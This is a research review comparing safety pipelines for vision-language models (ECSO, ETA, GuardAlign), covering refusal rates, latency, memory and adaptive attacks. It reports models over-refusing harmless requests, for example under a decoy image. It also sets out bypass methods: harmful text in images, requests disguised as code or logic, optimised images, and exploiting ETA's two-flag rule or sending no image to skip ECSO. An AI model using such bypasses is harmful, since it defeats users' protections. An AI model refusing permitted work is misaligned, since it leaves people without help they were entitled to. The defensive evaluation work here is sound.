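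A year later, *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 newer models by asking them only to describe pictures of written instructions. The instructions are harmless in half of the pictures and ask for something dangerous in the other half. Ren and colleagues prefer a "safe completion", in which the model describes the picture and warns about its content without passing on the harmful details.

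| Model | Refusals, harmless writing | Refusals, harmful writing | Safe completions, harmful writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |

Seventeen of the 18 models refused fewer than 2% of the pictures containing plainly harmless writing. But the models handled dangerous writing badly. Most either described it as if nothing were wrong or refused the whole request.

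The people tested for comparison scored 100% in both the refusal and safe completion columns, so a response can count as both. Most of GPT-5-Nano's refusals could therefore have been safe completions, while nearly all of GPT-4.1's were plain refusals, a distinction that is lost if only refusals are counted.

A correction step can produce a safe completion by rewriting the answer, but not by replacing it with a fixed refusal. Ren and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested models rather than pipelines added to them, so we can't tell from their results whether ETA's or ECSO's rewrites would count as safe completions.

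### Time on ordinary questions

Ding and colleagues timed both pipelines on two tests of everyday questions. The figures are seconds per answer:

| Model and test | No defence | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMBench | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, MMBench | 0.52 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B, ScienceQA | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

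ETA adds 0.1 seconds on average, about a quarter of what ECSO adds. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to ECSO's inaccurate self-judgement, which they say triggers too many unnecessary corrections. If ECSO flags as few answers on MMBench as Gou and colleagues found (1.23%), that can't be the main reason there. Even if each false alarm took five extra seconds, the average would rise by only 0.06 seconds, while ECSO added 0.25 seconds on LLaVA.

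Most of the delay must come from having the model judge its own answer. MMBench answers are very short, so asking for a second short answer roughly doubles the time. The check should add proportionally less time to longer answers, because the verdict is still a single word.

Hao and colleagues found that ECSO more than doubled the time for harmless MM-SafetyBench requests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 1.81 to 4.13 seconds. MLLM-Protector took 3.11 seconds and AdaShield took 1.85. For harmful requests, the unprotected model took 9.45 seconds, ECSO took 19.02 and AdaShield took 2.36. AdaShield saves time on harmful requests because a refusal is much shorter than a detailed answer.

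### Time on flagged questions

A correction by ETA takes far more work than a check. Suppose the draft and the corrected answer each have six sentences, and ETA considers five candidates for each sentence:

| Work | No defence | ETA, no flag | ETA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences the vision-language model writes | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Answers the reward model scores | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| Comparisons with CLIP | 0 | 1 | 26 |

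The 36 sentences consist of six in the discarded draft and 30 candidates, six of which the user receives. The reward model scores the draft and every candidate. CLIP processes the image once and compares it with only the 25 candidates for later sentences, because its score doesn't count for the first sentence.

A graphics processor can generate the five candidates for a sentence at the same time. This takes about as long as generating two ordinary answers instead of six, but it needs more memory, and scoring the candidates adds time.

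Zhu and colleagues measured the total time on harmful questions, where ETA makes many corrections. On the 265 questions of SPA-VL Harm, LLaVA-1.5-7B took 37 minutes without protection (8.4 seconds per question), 2 hours 30 minutes with ETA (34 seconds) and 42 minutes with GuardAlign (9.5 seconds). On MM-SafetyBench, it took 5 hours 2 minutes without protection, 13 hours 40 minutes with ETA and 5 hours 28 minutes with GuardAlign. ETA's averages include answers it didn't correct, so a corrected answer must take longer than the average.

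Each group timed its method on questions that favour it. Ding and colleagues timed ETA on ordinary questions, which rarely need a correction, while Zhu and colleagues timed GuardAlign on harmful ones, which often need one. GuardAlign inspects every image, and on SPA-VL it added about 1.1 seconds per question. If it adds as much to an ordinary request, it is much slower than ETA for most users.

The break-even point depends on how many requests are harmful. Take 0.1 extra seconds for ETA on an ordinary request, 25.6 on a harmful one, and 1.1 for GuardAlign on either. If $h$ is the share of harmful requests, the two methods take equal time when

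$$25.6h + 0.1(1-h) = 1.1$$

This gives $h \approx 4\%$. ETA is faster on average when the share of harmful requests is lower than that; otherwise GuardAlign is faster. The estimate is rough because it combines separate experiments with answers of different lengths, but a public service could easily receive few enough harmful requests for ETA to be faster.

### Memory and streaming

ETA's reward model has 8 billion parameters, more than the 7-billion-parameter models it often protects. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 16 gigabytes, compared with about 14 for the language backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B, so adding ETA more than doubles the memory needed for weights. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the memory for the reward model's weights, but it might shift the scores slightly and require a new threshold. The relative increase in memory is much smaller when the protected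 model is large. ECSO and GuardAlign avoid this increase because neither uses a reward model.

Drafting before judging also interferes with streaming, in which a chat service displays an answer while the model is still writing it. A pipeline that judges the complete draft can't show any of it until the check is finished. If an answer takes eight seconds to write, the user has to wait more than eight seconds to start reading, even if the check takes only a tenth of a second. With streaming, they could normally start almost immediately. Ding and colleagues measured the time to a complete answer, so their timings don't include this delay. Showing the draft as it is written and withdrawing it if it is flagged would avoid the wait, but the user might already have read something harmful.

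ETA could avoid most of the wait, because its image score is ready before the model starts to write. If the image passes, ETA never corrects the draft, so the service could stream the answer and skip the reward model. The image score has a false-alarm rate of 4.44%, so about 96% of harmless requests would stream normally. Even a corrected answer could appear one sentence at a time, since ETA never revises a sentence it has accepted. ECSO can't avoid the wait this way, because its only evaluator needs the finished draft.

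## Do they hold on current models and against an attacker who knows the defence?

Nearly all the evidence for ECSO, ETA and GuardAlign comes from fixed tests on open models, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. Many people use commercial models instead, often behind the company's own filters. An attacker can also read how a published defence works before choosing an image.

### What a fixed test leaves out

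FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are older than all three pipelines, so their images were not designed to get past the pipelines' evaluators. A defence that flagged every picture of black writing on a white background would do very well on FigStep, but anyone who knew the rule could defeat it by changing the colours.

Suppose a test has $n$ harmful requests and one published attack, $a_i$, for each. If $F(a)$ is the probability that the defended model gives a harmful answer to attack $a$, the test measures

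$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(a_i)$$

An attacker who knows the defence can try many attacks on the same request and keep the best one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A_i} F(a)$$

Here $A_i$ contains every attack the attacker has the resources to try, including the published one, so the second number can't be lower than the first. It could be almost the same as the first or close to 100%, and we can't tell which from a fixed test.

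Text defences can perform much worse against an attacker who knows them than in their developers' tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model processes for someone else). Developers usually test such defences with fixed attacks or with weak optimisation programs that aren't adapted to the defence. None of the 12 withstood strong attacks designed to defeat it. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the fixed attack succeeded in none. These results are a good reason not to treat the unsafe rates of ETA and ECSO as a measure of robustness, though they don't prove that either would fail.

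A fair adaptive test of a pipeline would give the attacker:

- the prompts, models and thresholds the pipeline uses, which for ETA are already public
- the chance to run the whole pipeline repeatedly and see the evaluators' scores
- control over both the image and the typed text
- enough time and computing power to improve an attack after it fails.

The test should count an attack as successful only if the final answer is harmful, because an attacker can easily get a harmless draft past an evaluator but gains nothing by it. Researchers should also report how many attempts each success took, since a defence that fails after 10,000 attempts is much more useful than one that fails after three.

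Some research on language models that act as judges also lacks adaptive tests. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which studies how easily attackers can mislead these models, does not test attackers who know the system prompt, filtering rules or detection mechanism, and leaves them to future work. It also leaves out attackers who change their approach during a conversation in response to the model's replies.

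### What the pipelines' developers tested

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO's safety mainly on MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe, which are both fixed test sets. They also tried an optimised image on MiniGPT-4, but it wasn't designed to get a harmful answer past ECSO's self-judgement.

The optimised image in Ding and colleagues' tests of ETA comes from research published in 2023, a year before ETA, so the image's creators could not have designed it to get a low score from ETA's image evaluator. The phrase that pushes the model to agree is also a general attack, not tailored to the safety prefix or the reward model. These tests show that ETA can stop some strong attacks, but the attacks weren't adaptive.

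Zhu and colleagues do describe an adaptive test of GuardAlign. They say that the attacks spread harmful content across many patches or hide it in fine textures, so that no single patch looks very suspicious. An optimisation program made the changes, with a limit on how far each colour value could move on a scale of 0 to 255. These are the unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the ordinary MM-SafetyBench images in the last row:

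| Attack | Limit | No defence | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-level | 16 | 69.09% | 5.78% | 2.15% |
| Patch-level | 32 | 74.55% | 5.93% | 2.36% |
| Auto-PGD | 16 | 80.60% | 4.27% | 3.23% |
| Auto-PGD | 32 | 90.30% | 4.48% | 3.65% |
| None (ordinary images) | – | 40.46% | 15.83% | 9.65% |

The attacks made the unprotected model much less safe, but they succeeded less often against GuardAlign than the ordinary images did. An attacker who knew about GuardAlign would have used the ordinary images and succeeded 9.65% of the time, so the program probably optimised the attack images against the unprotected model. To test GuardAlign properly, it would also have to optimise them to pass the patch detector, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether it did.

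The comparison with ordinary images is only approximate, because one answer to each of MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions cannot give 69.09%. Zhu and colleagues may have used fewer questions or averaged several runs. Even so, their claim that GuardAlign remains robust when attackers explicitly target it needs stronger evidence.

### How an attacker could use ETA's rule

ETA corrects a draft only if both evaluators flag it, so an attacker needs to get past only one of them. This is an inference from the published rule, not an experimental result.

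Suppose an attacker can get past the image score on 60% of harmful requests and past the reward model on 30%. ETA corrects a draft only when both evaluators flag it, so at least 60% of the harmful drafts would reach the attacker uncorrected, and as many as 90% if the two evaluators failed on different requests. If either flag were enough to trigger a correction, the attacker would have to get past both evaluators with the same attempt, which could work on at most 30% of requests.

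On SPA-VL Harm, requiring only one flag lowered the unsafe rate by about five percentage points. The questions in that test aren't designed to find the weaker evaluator, so the difference could be much larger against an attacker who looks for it.

When the harm is in the typed request, the image score is probably the weaker evaluator, because almost any ordinary picture will pass, like the holiday photo in the earlier example. The attack is harder when the picture has to carry the harmful content, because the picture must pass the image score and the model must still understand it.

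Another weakness of ETA, which a fixed test might not reveal, is that the same reward model judges the draft and chooses the sentences of the corrected answer. If that model wrongly scores some kind of harmful text highly, it could let a draft of that kind through or select such text during correction. A different model for the final check would be less likely to make the same mistake.

ECSO relies even more on a single model, which writes the draft, judges it and describes the image. An image that controls what the model writes might therefore influence all three steps. Gou and colleagues found that models judged their answers about equally well without the image, so a developer could leave it out of the judging step, but the model would still need it to write the description.

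### An unrelated image that makes ECSO work

Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested ECSO on five commercial models in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (August 2026). They disguised harmful requests as code to complete or as problems in formal logic, then sent them with or without an unrelated decoy image, a plain white picture containing one typed sentence about a mountain landscape.

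Each result covers 100 requests, and a language model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows how adding the decoy changed the results with ECSO in place:

| Model | Attack success, code | Attack success, logic | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% to 32% | 67% to 27% | 21% to 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% to 21% | 55% to 26% | 9% to 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% to 10% | 59% to 13% | 11% to 78% |
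| GPT-4o mini | 68% to 4% | 62% to 4% | 4% to 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% to 0% | 56% to 41% | 3% to 63% |

The drop in attack success was statistically significant in every case except Claude's code requests, where almost no attacks succeeded to begin with. Without ECSO, the decoy image changed attack success by −9 to +1 percentage points, so the image alone can't explain the large drops.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ECSO checks a draft answer only when the request includes an image. They call this a hypothesis because they can't inspect the companies' systems, but they ran ECSO themselves, as a series of requests to each model. A worked example in the paper confirms that their software returns the first draft unchecked when there is no image. Their ECSO therefore gave no defence on text-only requests, which explains why attack success on Flash-Lite's code requests was 83% with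 and without it.

The limitation is easy to fix, because ECSO's self-judgement doesn't need an image. When Ding and colleagues ran ECSO on AdvBench, which has only text, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 10.77% to 3.08%. A developer could check every draft without a decoy.

In the worked example, the user also sends code that disguises a request to make a pickup truck emit black smoke, but ECSO's later prompts contain that request in plain English. This could matter even more, because a plain harmful request is much easier to refuse and a real pipeline would have only the disguised version.

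If the software used the plain request throughout the experiment, the results greatly exaggerate how well ECSO handles disguised requests. The prompts are described only as using the "original query", which could mean the plain or the disguised version. Repeating the experiment with only the text the user sent would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Other images and open models

Zhang and colleagues also used a blank white picture and an ordinary photograph to check whether the landscape sentence mattered. On Flash-Lite's code requests, ECSO cut attack success from 84% to 14% with the blank picture and from 81% to 12% with the photograph. The sentence therefore isn't necessary, which is consistent with the software checking only whether an image is present.

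They also ran three open models on their own computers, without any company's filters. Adding the decoy to ECSO lowered attack success by these amounts:

| Model | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 45 points | 24 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 46 points | 22 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13 points | 7 points |

Without ECSO, the decoy changed attack success on these models by between −7 and +5 points. In the earlier experiment, a blank image made Pixtral-12B much easier to attack because the requests were openly harmful and the model refused many of them without an image. Here the disguise already gets past most refusals, so adding an image can make much less difference.

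A third disguise, which changes the meaning of the words instead of using code or symbols, gave mixed support. With ECSO, the decoy cut attack success from 32% to 17% on InternVL3, from 41% to 27% on Pixtral and from 43% to 23% on Qwen. On Qwen, however, the decoy cut it from 43% to 19% without ECSO, so the improvement there can't be attributed to ECSO.

### Why the decoy isn't a practical fix

The decoy made models refuse many harmless requests, even without ECSO. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 22% to 79% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the decoy, adding ECSO raised refusal rates by at most seven percentage points.

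Zhang and colleagues think the image activates safety behaviour inside the models, but the request may simply have confused them. If someone asks about one subject and attaches a sentence about mountains, a model may reply that the picture doesn't contain the answer, and a judge could count that as a refusal. A blank picture caused fewer refusals on Gemini 2.0 Flash than the landscape sentence (62% compared with 79%), so the content of the picture made some difference. Reading a sample of the refusals would help separate the two explanations.

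To avoid these refusals, Zhang and colleagues built a gated version. GPT-4.1 mini first decides whether the request looks disguised, and the software attaches the decoy only if it does. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with ECSO were:

| Measure | No decoy | Gated decoy | Decoy on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, code | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| Attack success, logic | 49% | 42% | 13% |
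| Harmless requests refused | 11% | 11% | 77% |

The gate recognised almost all the code requests but only 12% to 16% of the logic problems, and it wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless requests. Results were similar with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gated version therefore works only as well as its detector. A developer who has such a detector has little need for the decoy, because the software could send suspicious requests straight to ECSO's check. Zhang and colleagues also recommend this direct approach as the next step.

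### When the attacker targets ECSO

The same study includes a small adaptive test on GPT-4o mini, with 50 prompts for each disguise. One attack put text in the image to influence ECSO's caption. Another put instructions before the request, telling the model to begin harmlessly and leave out warnings.

| Condition | Attack success, code | Attack success, logic |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 78% | 62% |
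| ECSO with the decoy | 6% | 10% |
| Attack through the image | 24% | 12% |
| Attack through the extra words | 8% | 0% |
| Both attacks together | 2% | 0% |

The attack through the image raised the number of successes on code requests from 3 to 12. With only 50 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for 12 successes is about 14% to 37%. ECSO still prevented most of the harmful answers but lost a substantial part of its benefit.

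Zhang and colleagues read the 12 answers and found that most were unfinished code without the harmful content, so the judge may have overstated the attack's success. The researchers rescored their main results with three other judges, and attack success rates for the same code answers differed between judges by a factor of two to four. Adding the decoy to ECSO lowered attack success under all four judges, but the percentages aren't comparable with those from other papers.

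Combining the two attacks was less effective than using the image alone, because the pushy wording made the model refuse 46 of 50 requests. This doesn't make ECSO stronger, since an attacker would notice the refusals and go back to the more successful method. The relevant figure for code requests is therefore 24%.

An attacker could probably exceed even 24%. Zhang and colleagues used two ready-made attacks and didn't improve them after they failed. They also didn't test an attacker who puts the disguised request inside the attached image. They conclude that ECSO with the decoy isn't trivial to bypass, but they don't claim it is robust.

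If ECSO's later steps used the plain request, the test was also too easy for the defence, because extra words that an attacker added to the disguised text might never have reached the final prompt. The simplest adaptive attack against ordinary ECSO, as implemented in this study, is to send no image.

### What the tests on commercial models can tell us

Some commercial models now seem less vulnerable than older open models to harmful text in images. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests as set theory problems and found that moving the whole text into an image reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 54% to 34%. They suggest that developers have largely fixed the simple version of the attack. This evidence is indirect because the requests they moved into images were disguised, unlike the plain requests in FigStep.

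Moving the text into the image also exposed a weakness in SAGE, a defence that tells the model to check a request for harm before answering. When the set-theory problem was typed, SAGE cut the attack success rate on Flash-Lite from 54% to 4%. When the problem was in the image, SAGE made almost no difference (34% without it and 33% with it), because its instruction asked the model to analyse only the typed text. ECSO failed in this study on requests without images, so developers need to test defences on every combination of text and image that a user could send.

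Zhu and colleagues tried GuardAlign's patch detector on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4V, without the attention change, which outsiders can't make to these models. The safety scores below are apparently out of 10, with higher scores being safer:

| Model | SPA-VL | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.36 to 7.41 | 7.15 to 7.28 |
| GPT-4V | 7.02 to 7.23 | 6.97 to 7.06 |

These gains are very small. On 265 SPA-VL questions, a rise of 0.05 equals little more than one answer moving from the bottom of the scale to the top. The full method did better on InternVL2.5-78B, a large open model, raising three MM-SafetyBench scores by 0.82 to 0.98 points. The commercial models may have had less room to improve, or the attention change may matter more than the earlier tests on LLaVA suggested. Testing the detector alone on InternVL2.5-78B would help distinguish these explanations.

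ECSO is easier to add to a commercial model because it needs only ordinary requests and replies. At list prices, it raised the average cost of a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash from $0.00063 to $0.00086. That average includes text-only requests, for which Zhang and colleagues' software skipped the check, so a service that receives mostly images could pay more per request.

Companies can also put filters around a model, which makes it harder to tell what stopped an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of the code requests, whichever defence was in place. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a content filter in Anthropic's API, the service developers use to send requests to the model. The 1% attack success rate in the ECSO table therefore mostly reflects the filter and is little evidence of how well Claude or ECSO resists attacks.

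Developers can run OpenAI's moderation service, which accepts both text and images, before a request reaches the model. But image-reading guard models still miss many harmful requests. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this with OpenAI's service and two versions of GuardReasoner-VL.

Outside researchers can measure how well a model and its filters perform together, but they usually can't switch off a company's filter to test the model alone. They also can't give an attacker full knowledge of a filter whose design is secret. A company could test its own filter against a fully informed attacker and publish the attacker's budget and success rate without revealing how the filter works.

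Results for commercial models can also go out of date quickly. Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash before Zhang and colleagues ran the gated experiment, so they left it out. Three of the other four models are small, inexpensive versions, so their results may not apply to the most capable models from the same companies.
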